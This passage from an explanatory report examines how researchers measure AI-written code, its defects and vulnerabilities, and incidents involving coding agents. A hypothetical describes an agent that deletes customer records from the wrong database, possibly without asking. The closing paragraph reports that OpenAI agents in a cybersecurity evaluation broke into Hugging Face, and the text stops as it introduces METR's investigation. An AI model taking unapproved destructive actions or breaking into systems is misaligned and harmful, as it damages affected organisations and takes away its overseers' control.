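| Releases | 1.3 |

Smaller commits can't explain the whole pattern, because lines of code grew much faster than commits did. Demirer and colleagues argue that human work limits output in the later stages, where someone has to review the code and prepare a release. Agents may also write more lines than a person would need for the same function. In either case, counting lines will show a far larger gain than counting finished software.

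Demirer and colleagues also examined four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, sharply in two of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them.

### What company percentages count

Daniotti and colleagues support their method by noting that their 29% is close to the shares of AI-written code that Microsoft and Amazon reported in 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share depends on what is counted. The unit can be characters, lines, functions or whole changes, and "AI-written" can include anything from an autocompleted line to a change an agent made alone.

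Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). The article compares this figure with a survey by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools.

| Figure | Unit | What counts as AI | Later human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: 50% in autumn 2025, 75% in April 2026 | "New code" | Code that AI generated and engineers approved | Unclear whether Google subtracts them |
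| Sonar survey: average of 42% in 2025 | Code that respondents committed or contributed, by their own estimate | Code that AI generated or "significantly assisted" | Left to each respondent's judgment |
| Daniotti and colleagues: 29% at the end of 2024 | Python functions in US open-source work | Functions that the classifier recognises | Heavily edited functions may count as human |

The share of code attributed to AI can vary widely with the definition used. In an invented example, an agent writes 600 lines, and a developer deletes 200 of them, rewrites another 100, adds 100 new ones and merges the result as a single change. The agent wrote 75% of all the lines produced (600 of 800) and 60% of the lines merged (300 of 500). If the company counts changes that involved AI, the share is 100%.

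A company can in principle measure any of these more accurately than an outside researcher can, because its code editors and agents can log what they insert and it doesn't have to rely on commit trailers that may be missing. But outsiders can't interpret the company's figure unless it publishes its definition, and they can't compare two companies that define the share differently. Even one company's trend can mislead if the definition changes as its staff move from completion tools to agents.

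These shares also don't measure productivity. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day. If AI now writes 75 of those lines and people write the other 25, the AI share is 75% and the team produces as much code as before. If people still write 100 lines and AI adds 300, the share is again 75%, but the team produces four times as much code. The share also doesn't measure whether the code was useful or how long it took to check. In METR's first trial, developers with AI took longer to finish their tasks even though they appeared to write more code.

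Writing code is also only part of a developer's job. If it takes 30% of working time and AI saves three quarters of that, the job takes 22.5% less time. If checking the AI's code then takes 10% of the original working time, the saving falls to 12.5%. That is still worthwhile, but much less than "75% of code" might suggest.

According to Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, Pichai said in October 2026 that the percentage of code written by AI had lost its relevance and that Google now tracks productivity and quality.

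### From AI-written code to faster AI research

People also cite these shares as evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. But even if AI writes most of the code at a leading laboratory, this speeds up research only if the code saves researchers time and a shortage of code is one of the things slowing them down. Researchers also need ideas, computing power for experiments and time to interpret the results.

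The model that Demirer and colleagues use for software shows why the second step matters. It treats each stage of production as a combination of code from the previous stage and human effort. If the supply of code became unlimited but human effort stayed the same, output would rise at most by a factor of

(1 − θ)^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

Here θ is the weight of code in that stage, and σ measures how easily code can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so the two are poor substitutes. An unlimited supply of code would raise output by at most 26% if θ is one half, and by at most 59% if θ is three quarters.

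The estimate comes from public software projects, and AI research may differ. The limit also applies only while people do the remaining work. If AI also reviews the code, designs the experiments and interprets the results, research could speed up far more than these figures suggest. But a laboratory's share of AI-written code would be a poor way to detect this, because once the share is close to 100%, it can hardly rise further even if AI takes over more of the research.

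A direct test would measure how long comparable research projects take with and without AI, or how much a laboratory learns from the same amount of computing power. Company figures for the share of code written by AI show that AI tools have become part of everyday work, so these figures are better evidence of adoption than of speed.

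## Studies of defects and code quality

Counts of commits and lines do not show whether the code works. To compare defects in AI and human code, researchers have to link each bug to whoever wrote the faulty lines. Git does not record that link, so researchers reconstruct it from later bug fixes.

### Tracing a bug to the commit that caused it

Most studies use some form of SZZ, a method that Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. It works backwards from the repair:

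1. Find the commits that fixed bugs, by searching their messages for a bug number or a word such as "fix".
2. List the lines that each fix changed or deleted.
3. Find the earlier commit that last changed those lines, and treat it as the cause of the bug.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that SZZ could trace. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, Devin added a line that used an undefined variable, which would crash the program when the line ran. The maintainer removed the variable 42 days later. SZZ would start from the maintainer's commit and trace the line it changed back to Devin's commit. Devin's commit message began with "fix:", so a study could count that commit as both a repair and the cause of a bug.

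SZZ would probably fail to identify the source of another bug in the same study. In Intel's camera software librealsense, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but did not define the constant. A maintainer added the missing definition about three weeks later. Because the definition was a new line, SZZ would have no earlier version of it to trace. The maintainer's commit also fixed another problem, so SZZ might trace those changes instead and attribute the bug to someone else.

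Later versions of SZZ avoid some errors. According to *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026), one version ignores refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. But a comparison of AI and human code depends on labels for which commits fix bugs and who wrote the commits that introduced those bugs. Either label may be wrong, and none of these versions can correct it.

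### Bug labels were unreliable before coding agents

In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) examined more than 7,000 issue reports from five open-source projects. They judged that 33.8% of the reports filed as bugs were about something else, such as a new feature or the documentation. On average, 39% of the files that the records marked as defective had never had a bug.

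Bird and colleagues (2009) found in *Fair and Balanced?* that developers mark only some of their bug fixes as such in a project's history, and that the marked fixes were not typical of all fixes. AI signatures may likewise mark only some AI-written code, and that code may not be typical of the rest.

Errors in bug labels matter most when they depend on who wrote the code. Khosravani and Mockus found bug-fix keywords in 55.4% of Claude Code's commits and 41.8% of human-labelled commits in the same projects, and concluded that developers use the agent disproportionately for repairs. But a typical Claude Code message is about seven times as long as a human one, so it has more chances to contain a word like "fix". On a test sample of 288 commits, their keyword search had a precision of 91% and a recall of 82%. These figures don't show whether false matches are more common in long messages.

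Correcting the bug labels can change a result. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) summarises a survival study by Rahman and Shihab, which found that developers changed agent code less often than human code, but that the changes were more often bug fixes than adaptations to new needs. In their follow-up study, Rahman and colleagues corrected for classification errors and found that bug fixes made up about a quarter of the changes to both agent and human code.

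### Reverts and bug fixes in the census

Khosravani and Mockus also used their census of public repositories to compare the quality of three agents' commits with that of commits labelled as human in the same projects. One measure was how often developers reverted a commit, or undid it with a later one.

| Agent | AI-labelled commits reverted | Human-labelled commits reverted | How often AI commits preceded human bug fixes, relative to chance |
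|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |

The last column comes from a simplified form of SZZ. For each bug fix by a person, Khosravani and Mockus looked up the previous commit to the same file, regardless of which lines it had changed. They divided the proportion of these earlier commits that were AI-labelled by the AI share of all commits in the project. A ratio of 1 would mean that AI commits precede human bug fixes as often as chance predicts.

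Khosravani and Mockus read the low ratios as evidence against the idea that AI commits systematically introduce more defects, but they also call these ratios the weakest evidence in their quality comparison. Between 15% and 46% of later commits were missing from their archive, so the previous commit they found was often not the true one.

They checked the simplified method against line-by-line SZZ on 357 pairs of human bug fixes and files. The two methods agreed on whether AI or a human caused the bug in 99% of cases. But line-by-line SZZ traced only 1.1% of the cases to AI, so a method that labeled every case "human" would also have agreed 99% of the time.

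Undeclared AI work is an unlikely explanation for Claude Code's low revert rate. If that work resembles declared work, counting it as human makes the measured gap between human and Claude Code revert rates smaller than the true one. For human code to have the same 1.1% revert rate as declared Claude Code work, developers would have to revert undeclared AI commits much more often than declared ones. The revert rate for undeclared commits would have to be about 6% if they make up 10% of the human-labelled group, or about 2.8% if they make up 30%.

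Differences in the work could explain more of the gap. If the keyword counts are right and nobody ever reverts a bug fix, Claude Code's larger share of bug fixes would lower its expected revert rate from 1.6% to about 1.2%. That drop is roughly three quarters of the gap. The real effect is probably smaller, since people do revert some fixes, but other differences between tasks could add to it.

A revert is also an imperfect sign of a defect. People revert working code when plans change, and they often repair faulty code without reverting it. If an agent can produce a repair in minutes, its users may have less reason to revert. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands has more reverts because people often use it in new projects, where experiments are common. But the human-labelled commits come from the same projects, so this explains the difference only if people gave the agent the more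 experimental tasks.

The bug-fix ratios may also be low because they count only bugs that people fixed. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 projects and found that agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agent-written lines.

In a hypothetical project, AI makes 200 of 1,000 commits, and one commit in ten introduces a bug, whoever wrote it. Agents fix 10 of the 20 bugs introduced by AI commits and 8 of the 80 introduced by human commits. People fix the other 10 AI bugs and 72 human bugs. AI commits therefore account for 12% of the bugs that people fix but 20% of all commits. The ratio of these shares is 0.61, although AI and human commits are equally likely to introduce a bug.

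Second, agents and people tend to work in different parts of a project, as Xia and Miller infer from how often agents change agent-written code. If AI makes 20% of a project's commits but only 7% of those in the files where people fix bugs, the ratio will be about 0.35 even if AI commits are just as faulty as people's. Signatures missing at random would leave the ratio unchanged, because they would lower the AI-labelled shares of commits before bug fixes and of all commits by the same proportion.

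### Studies that find more problems in AI-labelled code

Liu and colleagues studied 302,579 AI-labelled commits from 6,299 GitHub projects. They identified these commits by account names, author details and co-author trailers, then ran automated code checkers on the files before and after each commit. About 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of the 484,366 problems, 89.3% were "code smells", signs that code will be hard to maintain. The commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed.

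Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems they could follow were still in the latest version of the project. That figure can't show that AI code is worse than human code, because the study has no human comparison group. They left one out deliberately because developers may use AI without leaving a trace, and an unreliable baseline could bias the results.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, used a human baseline. They searched for files with comments crediting an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and used rules and a language model to remove irrelevant mentions. For each of the 19,816 AI files, they looked for two files labelled as human-written from the same project, in the same programming language and of similar length. They did not match the files by task, and most of the AI code came from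 general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, not from coding agents.

A code checker raised 12.81 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 11.58 per 1,000 lines of code labelled as human. The rate of outright errors was almost the same, but high-severity security alerts were twice as common in AI code (0.93 against 0.46). AI code had more high-risk alerts in JavaScript (4.02 against 1.14) but fewer in the closely related TypeScript (0.08 against 0.79).

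A later revision of the study reversed the overall result. Mao and colleagues took the human code from before each project's first known AI commit and changed how they defined a unit of AI code. AI code then had fewer alerts than human code, 10.04 per 1,000 lines compared with 13.56. Undeclared AI work may have lowered the alert rate of the original human group, or older code may contain more problems. The new definition of AI code could also have contributed.

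CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, published the widely reported *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report*. It compares 320 pull requests co-authored by AI with 150 that CodeRabbit classed as human-only. According to ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws*, the AI pull requests averaged 10.83 issues each, 68% more than the 6.45 in the human ones. CodeRabbit's David Loker acknowledged that authorship was difficult to check.

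Counting issues per pull request also makes longer pull requests look worse. If the AI pull requests were 68% longer, both groups would have the same number of issues per line. A difference of that size is plausible, since in Horikawa and colleagues' data the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines and the median human-labelled commit changed 21.

Xia and Miller made the most detailed comparison. They identified agent commits by author names, email addresses and signatures, and followed each line added between May 2025 and May 2026 until someone changed or deleted it. They classified the commit that made each change, for example as a bug fix or a new feature. They compared agent and human lines within the same project and adjusted for each file's role, which is only a rough substitute for matching tasks.

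Overall, developers and agents changed agent-written lines about as often as human-written lines, but bug-fix commits changed agent-written lines at a 51% higher rate (confidence interval 6% to 116%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines. Code checkers also found 14% more security warnings per line in agent commits and 51% more high-severity ones. These warnings don't depend on who later fixed the code, although they are not confirmed vulnerabilities.

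### Agent, editor or reviewer?

All these comparisons treat a change as the work of one author. But Horikawa and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests had undergone further changes. Suppose an agent writes a function, a reviewer asks for a faster version, the agent rewrites it, and a developer changes two lines before the merge. If a bug later turns up in one of those two lines, line-by-line SZZ will attribute it to the developer if the project kept the commits separate, or to the agent if the project squashed them and the trailer survived. It won't attribute the bug to the reviewer in either case.

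Reviewers also direct some of the agents' work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) classified people's review comments in repositories that had both agent and human pull requests. Commands to an agent made up 25.9% of the comments on agent pull requests and 1.6% of those on human pull requests. When an agent carries out such a command badly, the fault may lie in the instruction, the code or both.

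Human revision can raise or lower the measured quality of agent code. It removes defects before the merge, which makes the agent's work look better than it was. It can also add defects, which researchers then count against the agent. The quality of merged code is the right measure for a project deciding whether to accept agent contributions, because it includes the effect of review, but it is misleading for someone choosing between agents unless the agents' work received similar review.

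Rejection has a similar effect. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) studied popular Python projects whose maintainers had rejected 10% of Codex's pull requests and 62% of Devin's. A study of merged code would therefore compare nearly all of Codex's work with the minority of Devin's that maintainers accepted. Rejections are also a poor measure of failures. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent.

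If nobody edited the agent's faulty line, the defect is the agent's error, and also a review failure if a reviewer could reasonably have caught it. Xia and Miller found some evidence that review matters. When a project's share of pull requests merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, the rate of later changes to its agent code, relative to its human code, was about 6% higher. But that share and five other project characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects, and projects that skip reviews may also be careless in other ways.

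If someone edited a line that the agent wrote, the final version doesn't show who caused the defect. Researchers would have to compare the agent's original version with the edited one to see when the fault first appeared. This becomes harder after the merge, because people keep working on the code. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which human developers made most of the later changes to agent-generated files.

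### Why the results conflict

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used SZZ to compare 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human-labelled ones. The agent pull requests were about as likely to introduce bugs, or slightly less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The data ended in November 2025, so developers had little time to find bugs in the newest code. If the agent pull requests were newer on average, the study would have missed more of their bugs.

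| Study | How it labelled AI work | Human comparison | Result for AI-labelled work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosravani and Mockus | Bot accounts, message signatures, author names | Other commits in the same projects | Fewer reverts for two of three agents; less often followed by human bug fixes |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | AIDev's rules for pull requests | Equal number of merged pull requests | Similar or slightly fewer bugs |
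| Xia and Miller | Author names, email addresses, signatures | Lines in the same project, adjusted for file role | More bug-fix changes and security warnings |
| Mao and colleagues | Comments in the code | Files matched by project, language and length | More alerts at first, fewer after revision |
| CodeRabbit | AI co-authorship | 150 pull requests classed as human-only | More issues per pull request |
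| Liu and colleagues | Account names, author details, trailers | None | No comparison possible |

The sharpest conflict is between Khosravani and Mockus, who found a ratio of 0.33 for Claude Code, and Xia and Miller, who found a corresponding ratio of 1.51 for agents in general. Both studies label commits mainly by signatures and count undeclared AI work as human. Random labelling errors would move both ratios towards 1, so they can't explain why one is below 1 and the other above.

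Labels may matter more in other comparisons, because they determine which tools a study covers. Codex opened about three quarters of the merged agent pull requests that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected, but the census's quality figures don't include it. Some of the disagreement between the two studies could therefore reflect real differences between agents.

Differences in the outcome measures could explain much more of the sharpest conflict. In Xia and Miller's data, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines after 180 days, and people made slightly more than half of those changes. If the study had counted only fixes by people, as the census did, the figure would be just over 2%, compared with at most 2.7% for human lines. The ratio would fall from about 1.5 to roughly 0.8. The remaining gap between 0.8 and 0.33 could be due to differences in the files that people and agents work on,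 or to commits missing from the archive.

Xia and Miller's measure is also biased, because it counts changed lines rather than bugs. Suppose agent code and human code each contain 100 bugs. People fix all the bugs in the human code, changing 10 lines per bug, for a total of 1,000 lines. In the agent code, people fix 75 bugs, changing 10 lines per bug, and agents fix the other 25, changing 30 lines per bug, for a total of 1,500 lines. Agents changed half of those lines, close to the share Xia and Miller found, and the measured rate is 50% higher for agent code even though the number of bugs is the same.

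This may not be what happened, since Xia and Miller do not report how many lines each fix changed. When they counted each later commit once instead of counting lines, the mix of maintenance work still differed between agent and human code, but only slightly. *Who Finishes the Job?* avoids the problem by measuring whether each merged pull request later received a fix.

Their result still deserves more weight than the census ratio because they traced individual lines, included fixes by agents and accounted for how long each line was under observation. The extra security warnings support the same conclusion and don't depend on later fixes. But the evidence is stronger for a higher rate of security warnings than for 51% more bugs.

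It is harder to estimate how much task mix contributes, because none of these studies matched tasks. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that repository studies lack a human version of the same software to compare with the AI version. Researchers can get both versions by setting programming exercises, but those leave out most of the work of maintaining a real project.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of a company that told its developers to use AI, shows how the circumstances of the work can be mistaken for a difference in code quality. It compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month and adjusted for their size. After an AI-labelled pull request, the developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, and 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. The difference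 between the two effects was well within chance (p = 0.78). Faulty AI code would not explain the increase in new features, so the developers were probably just busier at those times.

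## Records of vulnerabilities and safety incidents

An ordinary bug often leaves no record beyond the commit that fixed it. A security vulnerability in widely used software usually also gets a public advisory, which describes the flaw, rates its severity and may link to the fix. Many vulnerabilities also get a number in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Advisories don't record who or what wrote the flawed code, so researchers again have to look for signatures.

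### From an advisory to an AI signature

Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab has tracked vulnerabilities in AI-written code since May 2025. Its project takes its name from "vibe coding", in which a programmer describes the desired result and accepts the generated code without reading it closely. The methods page of the Vibe Security Radar and Georgia Tech SSLab's notes on the software describe five main steps:

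1. Collect advisories from public databases, including GitHub's and the US National Vulnerability Database.
2. Find the commit that fixed each vulnerability, through links in the advisory or a search of GitHub.
3. Trace the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced the flaw, using a form of SZZ. If that commit is a squash, look up the original commits on GitHub.
4. Search the introducing commit for a co-author trailer, a bot's email address or another AI signature.
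5. Have an AI agent read the project's Git history and judge whether AI-written code helped cause the vulnerability. A quicker check by a language model first removes commits that are clearly unrelated.

Looking behind squashed commits recovers some signatures that the main branch has lost, which most of the defect studies could not do.

The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reports that the radar had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories by March 20, 2026. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* rates 14 of them critical and 25 high. About 18 dated from 2025 and 56 from the first three months of 2026, including 35 from March. The Georgia Tech SSLab dashboard later showed 78 cases through March 24.

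The lab calls its numbers a strict lower bound, but that is true only if every confirmed case is correct. The AI agent can misjudge a cause, and a person may have written the vulnerable line in a signed commit. Such errors are probably much rarer than missed cases, but they could make the count slightly too high for the work it covers.

### How many cases are missing?

Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Zhao bases the estimate on projects like OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that connects to chat services. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories, and Zhao says its developers relied heavily on vibe coding. The radar could confirm only about 20 cases because the developers had removed most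 traces of AI tools.

If AI caused all 300 of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities, the radar found one in 15 of them. A multiplier of five to ten would mean AI caused 100 to 200. Either is possible, because people write some of the code even in a project that uses AI heavily, and the lab has no record of which lines they wrote.

OpenClaw is also a poor basis for estimating what the radar misses elsewhere. Other projects account for about 54 of the 74 confirmed cases, and the total depends on how much AI work they hide:

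| AI-caused cases in OpenClaw | AI-caused cases in other projects | Total | Multiple of 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 54 (none hidden) | 204 | 2.8 |
| 300 | 54 (none hidden) | 354 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 270 (four in five hidden) | 570 | 7.7 |
| 300 | 810 (hidden as often as in OpenClaw) | 1,110 | 15 |

In the second row, OpenClaw alone brings the total almost to the bottom of Zhao's range. Reaching the upper half would also require many hidden cases in other projects. Such cases are plausible because completion tools leave no signature in any project, but the OpenClaw cases don't show how many there are.

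The count is also low because the radar needs a fix to have lines to trace, and most advisories have no known fix. The dashboard reports 46,831 advisories scanned, of which 24% had one. If AI caused vulnerabilities equally often in the other 76%, there would be 325 cases instead of the 78 confirmed, not including any missed because of missing signatures.

Zhao gives The Register a second argument for a higher number. Claude Code appears in more than 4% of public GitHub commits, so if AI had caused only 74 of about 50,000 vulnerabilities, its code would be far safer than human code, which Zhao does not find credible. But the 4% must also count only signed commits, because nobody can count the unsigned ones. Both figures leave out unsigned work, so it can't explain the difference between them.

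Old code could explain the low count, since many advisories from 2025 and 2026 concern code that people wrote years earlier. Of the roughly 11,200 vulnerabilities the radar could trace, 4% is about 450. If five sixths of the 11,200 were in code that predates the wide use of agents, the expected number would fall to 75, even if AI code were exactly as risky as human code. The low count is no evidence that AI code is safer, as Zhao says, but it also isn't strong evidence of hundreds of hidden cases.

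The lab plans to identify AI code by its style, without relying on signatures. The best detector in the large test by Horikawa and colleagues caught about half of the signed AI commits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the human-labelled ones. If 5% of the radar's 11,200 traced vulnerabilities came from AI, such a detector would flag about 280 AI commits and 670 human ones. The radar's last step is not designed to remove those 670, because it checks whether the flagged commit caused the vulnerability, and these commits did.

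The radar's monthly count would have risen even if AI's share of new vulnerabilities had stayed the same, because the total number of advisories rose. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub's reviewed advisories from all causes numbered at most 422 a month in 2025 and at least 1,366 a month from March to July 2026. The radar's count grew faster, from fewer than three a month in 2025 to 35 in March 2026, which fits the growing use of agents but could also reflect more signatures.

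### Why Claude Code comes first

The Register attributes 27 of the 35 cases in March to Claude Code, four to Copilot, two to Devin, and one each to Cursor and a tool called Aether. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code leads mostly because it "always leaves a signature" (it does by default), while Copilot's inline suggestions leave none. Claude Code's popularity is probably another reason.

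A tool that rarely signs its commits can therefore look safer in a ranking by count. Suppose tools A and B each write 10,000 commits, and one commit in 100 introduces a vulnerability that later gets an advisory. If tool A signs 90% of its commits and tool B signs 5%, the radar would find 90 cases for A and 5 for B. Even if B's code were three times as risky as A's, its count would be only 15. A's maker could cut its count from 90 to 5 by signing as rarely as B, without making its code safer.

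Dividing each tool's count of cases by its number of signed commits would correct for differences in how many signed commits the tools have. Tool A has 90 cases in 9,000 signed commits and tool B has five in 500, so both have a rate of 1%. If B were three times as risky as A, its rate would be 3%. This comparison works only if each tool's signed commits are typical of all its commits.

The denominator also has to match how the radar finds cases. It should include only commits to projects whose vulnerabilities get advisories, because a flaw in an abandoned hobby project will never appear in the numerator. The commits should also come from the same period and have been public for about the same length of time, because flaws can take years to find. To compare AI with people, the lab would need the same two numbers for human-labelled commits.

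*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, reports a rate of new security warnings. It ran an automated security checker on each project before and after a commit and counted the new warnings in the changed files.

| How people made the commit | New security warnings per 1,000 committed lines |
|---|---|
| Vibe coding | 0.47 |
| Working together with an agent | 0.15 |
| Without an agent | 0.12 |

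Vibe-coded commits had warnings at almost four times the rate of human-only commits, while the rate for collaborative commits was only slightly higher than for human-only ones. These warnings are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and people may choose vibe coding for different tasks. But unlike the radar's count, this comparison can suggest how risky a way of working is.

Other researchers have already cited the count as if it measured a rate. *VibeGuard* (2026) lists the 74 cases among findings on the security cost of AI-generated code, next to an experiment in which Copilot wrote vulnerable code in about 40% of security-sensitive scenarios. The experiment did measure a rate, although for scenarios that researchers had chosen as risky, while the 74 cases show only that AI-written vulnerabilities reach public software.

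### Agents that help fix vulnerabilities

Agents also repair vulnerabilities. To look for such repairs, Segal and colleagues collected all 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed by September 23, 2026, and searched the histories of 7,643 repositories for signs of agents. They kept only the signs on commits that an advisory linked to.

This gave 469 advisories. In 448 of them, a cited commit named an AI tool or mentioned AI assistance. In the other 21, the commit had only added an agent's instructions or settings to the project. Claude appeared in 306 of the 448, Copilot in 57, Cursor in 42 and Codex in 12. Segal and colleagues warn that these figures are not market shares.

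Commit messages identified 447 of the 448 advisories, while bot accounts in the author or committer field identified only four. Khosravani and Mockus found a similar pattern in their census of Claude Code's commits.

A manual check of the matches removed 29 advisories because the search had matched human co-authors with the first name Devin to the AI agent Devin. One of these people had contributed to fixes for 32 advisories, four of which stayed in the dataset because their commits also mentioned AI assistance. The same mistake could make an agent look responsible for vulnerabilities that a person introduced.

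The share of advisories with signs of an agent rose from 0.05% in 2024 to 1.0% in 2025 and 4.1% in the first nine months of 2026. It was between 6.4% and 9.9% in each of the last three of those months. About half of the vulnerabilities in these advisories were of high or critical severity, similar to other advisories from the same months, so agents were helping with serious flaws as well as minor ones.

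GitHub did not review these advisories any faster. They waited an average of 22.0 days, compared with 19.5 days for others published in the same months, and the difference could be due to chance. Advisories from 2022 to 2025 had waited an average of 35.2 days, so a comparison with that period alone could have made it seem that agents sped up reviews. Most of the difference from the earlier period came from a change in how advisories reach GitHub.

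It would be tempting to set the 448 advisories with credit for an agent against the radar's 78 with blame and conclude that agents fix many more vulnerabilities than they cause. But the two studies apply different tests:

| | Blame, in the Vibe Security Radar | Credit, in *Agents on the Patch Path* |
|---|---|---|
| Commit examined | The one that introduced the flaw | Any commit the advisory cites, usually the fix |
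| How researchers find it | By tracing lines back through Git | By following a link |
| Check on AI's role | An AI agent investigates whether AI-written code helped cause the flaw | Two researchers confirm the signature, not what the commit did |
| Period covered | To March 24, 2026 | To September 23, 2026 |

An agent gets credit more easily than blame. It gets credit if its name is on a cited commit, even if that commit only adds a test or copies the repair to an older version. It gets blame only if it signed a commit that the radar can trace and then classifies as a cause.

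Agents also get credit for fixes sooner than they get blamed for vulnerabilities, because fixes are recent and many vulnerabilities are old. Suppose agents wrote 1% of commits three years ago and write 10% now, they cause and fix vulnerabilities in proportion to their share of the work, and every vulnerability takes three years to find. Agents would then get credit for 10% of this year's fixes and blame for 1% of the vulnerabilities found this year. Their share of the blame would rise later, as people find the vulnerabilities in today's code.

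OpenClaw had 629 reviewed advisories by September, more than any other project in the data. If its developers removed AI signatures from both new features and repairs, most of the vulnerabilities its agents introduced and most of the fixes they wrote would not be attributed to them. These omissions would cancel out in a comparison only if developers removed signatures equally often from both kinds of work. A fairer test would take one set of advisories, search the commits that introduced each vulnerability and those that fixed it for the same signatures, and check by hand what each commit did.

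### Outages with a disputed cause

Outsiders can examine the public history of open-source code after a vulnerability is found, but when a company's service fails, they usually see only the failure and the company's explanation.

In November 2026, a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), in The Week, links them to AI in its title. The official accounts do not support AI as a general explanation. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), from the Associated Press, reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that criminals had caused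 them.

That statement covers only a common cause and deliberate attacks, so an agent could still have written one company's faulty update. Microsoft separately denied that AI had caused its outage and, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade. No public evidence shows that an agent caused any of these outages, but outsiders cannot check who or what wrote the changes involved.

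The Associated Press also describes an indirect connection. AI tools are finding many new vulnerabilities, and the rush to patch them can cause faults of its own. The US director of national intelligence gave this as the reason for the NSA's outage. In that account AI contributed to the outage, although no agent wrote bad code or ran a harmful command. A headline about an "AI-driven" outage and a company's denial can both be accurate if they refer to different roles:

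| AI's role | Example | Record that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI service fails | Chatbot outages in September 2026 | The provider's monitoring data |
| An agent writes faulty code | A case in the Vibe Security Radar | Authorship of the faulty lines |
| An agent takes a harmful action | The Hugging Face break-in | Logs that distinguish agents from people |
| AI finds a flaw, and a hurried patch causes a fault | The NSA outage, by the official account | The organisation's reasons for the patch |

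Databases of AI incidents can mix these roles. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, covers a day when ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had problems. It includes an AI-written summary and an explanation that the monitor classes the event as an incident or hazard because AI systems malfunctioned and users lost access to them.

These fields show that an AI system was involved and what harm followed. They would not help a researcher determine whether coding agents cause outages, because this entry would count as an AI incident even if a person's mistake had brought the chatbots down. Conversely, if an agent wrote an update that caused an outage at a bank, but the bank never mentioned the agent, a monitor that depends on public reports would have no basis for including the event. To study agents, researchers would need separate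 fields for the agent's action, the account it used, the person who approved the action, and the evidence for each.

### When an agent uses a person's login

Even the company may be unable to fill in those fields. An agent on a developer's computer often uses the developer's login, just as its commits carry the developer's name. Systems that the agent connects to may then record everything it does as the developer's actions.

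An engineer might ask an agent to clean up a test database, and the agent might connect to the wrong database and delete customer records. The database's log would show that the engineer's account deleted them at 14:05. The entry would be the same whether the engineer typed the command, the engineer approved it after the agent proposed it, or the agent ran it without asking.

The company might call this human error because the engineer gave the agent too much access, while a newspaper might report that an AI agent deleted customer data. Both could be right, since one describes who allowed the action and the other describes what carried it out. The remedy depends on whether the engineer approved the command, which can't be determined from the log. If the engineer approved it without reading it, the company has a problem with review, but if the agent never asked, the company needs to restrict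 what agents can do.

Shared logins also distort incident counts. If every agent uses a person's account, a company that searches its logs for incidents caused by agents will find none, and its count of human errors will include the agents' mistakes. The company also can't block a faulty agent's login without locking out the engineer who shares it.

Giving the agent its own account only partly solves this. If a whole team uses one agent account, the log identifies the agent but no longer shows who gave the instruction. A useful record includes both, as commits by GitHub's server-based Copilot agent do.

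### Counting the agents that broke into Hugging Face

The records of one serious incident did distinguish the agents from people and from each other. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three outside investigators learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two were from METR and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, was from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

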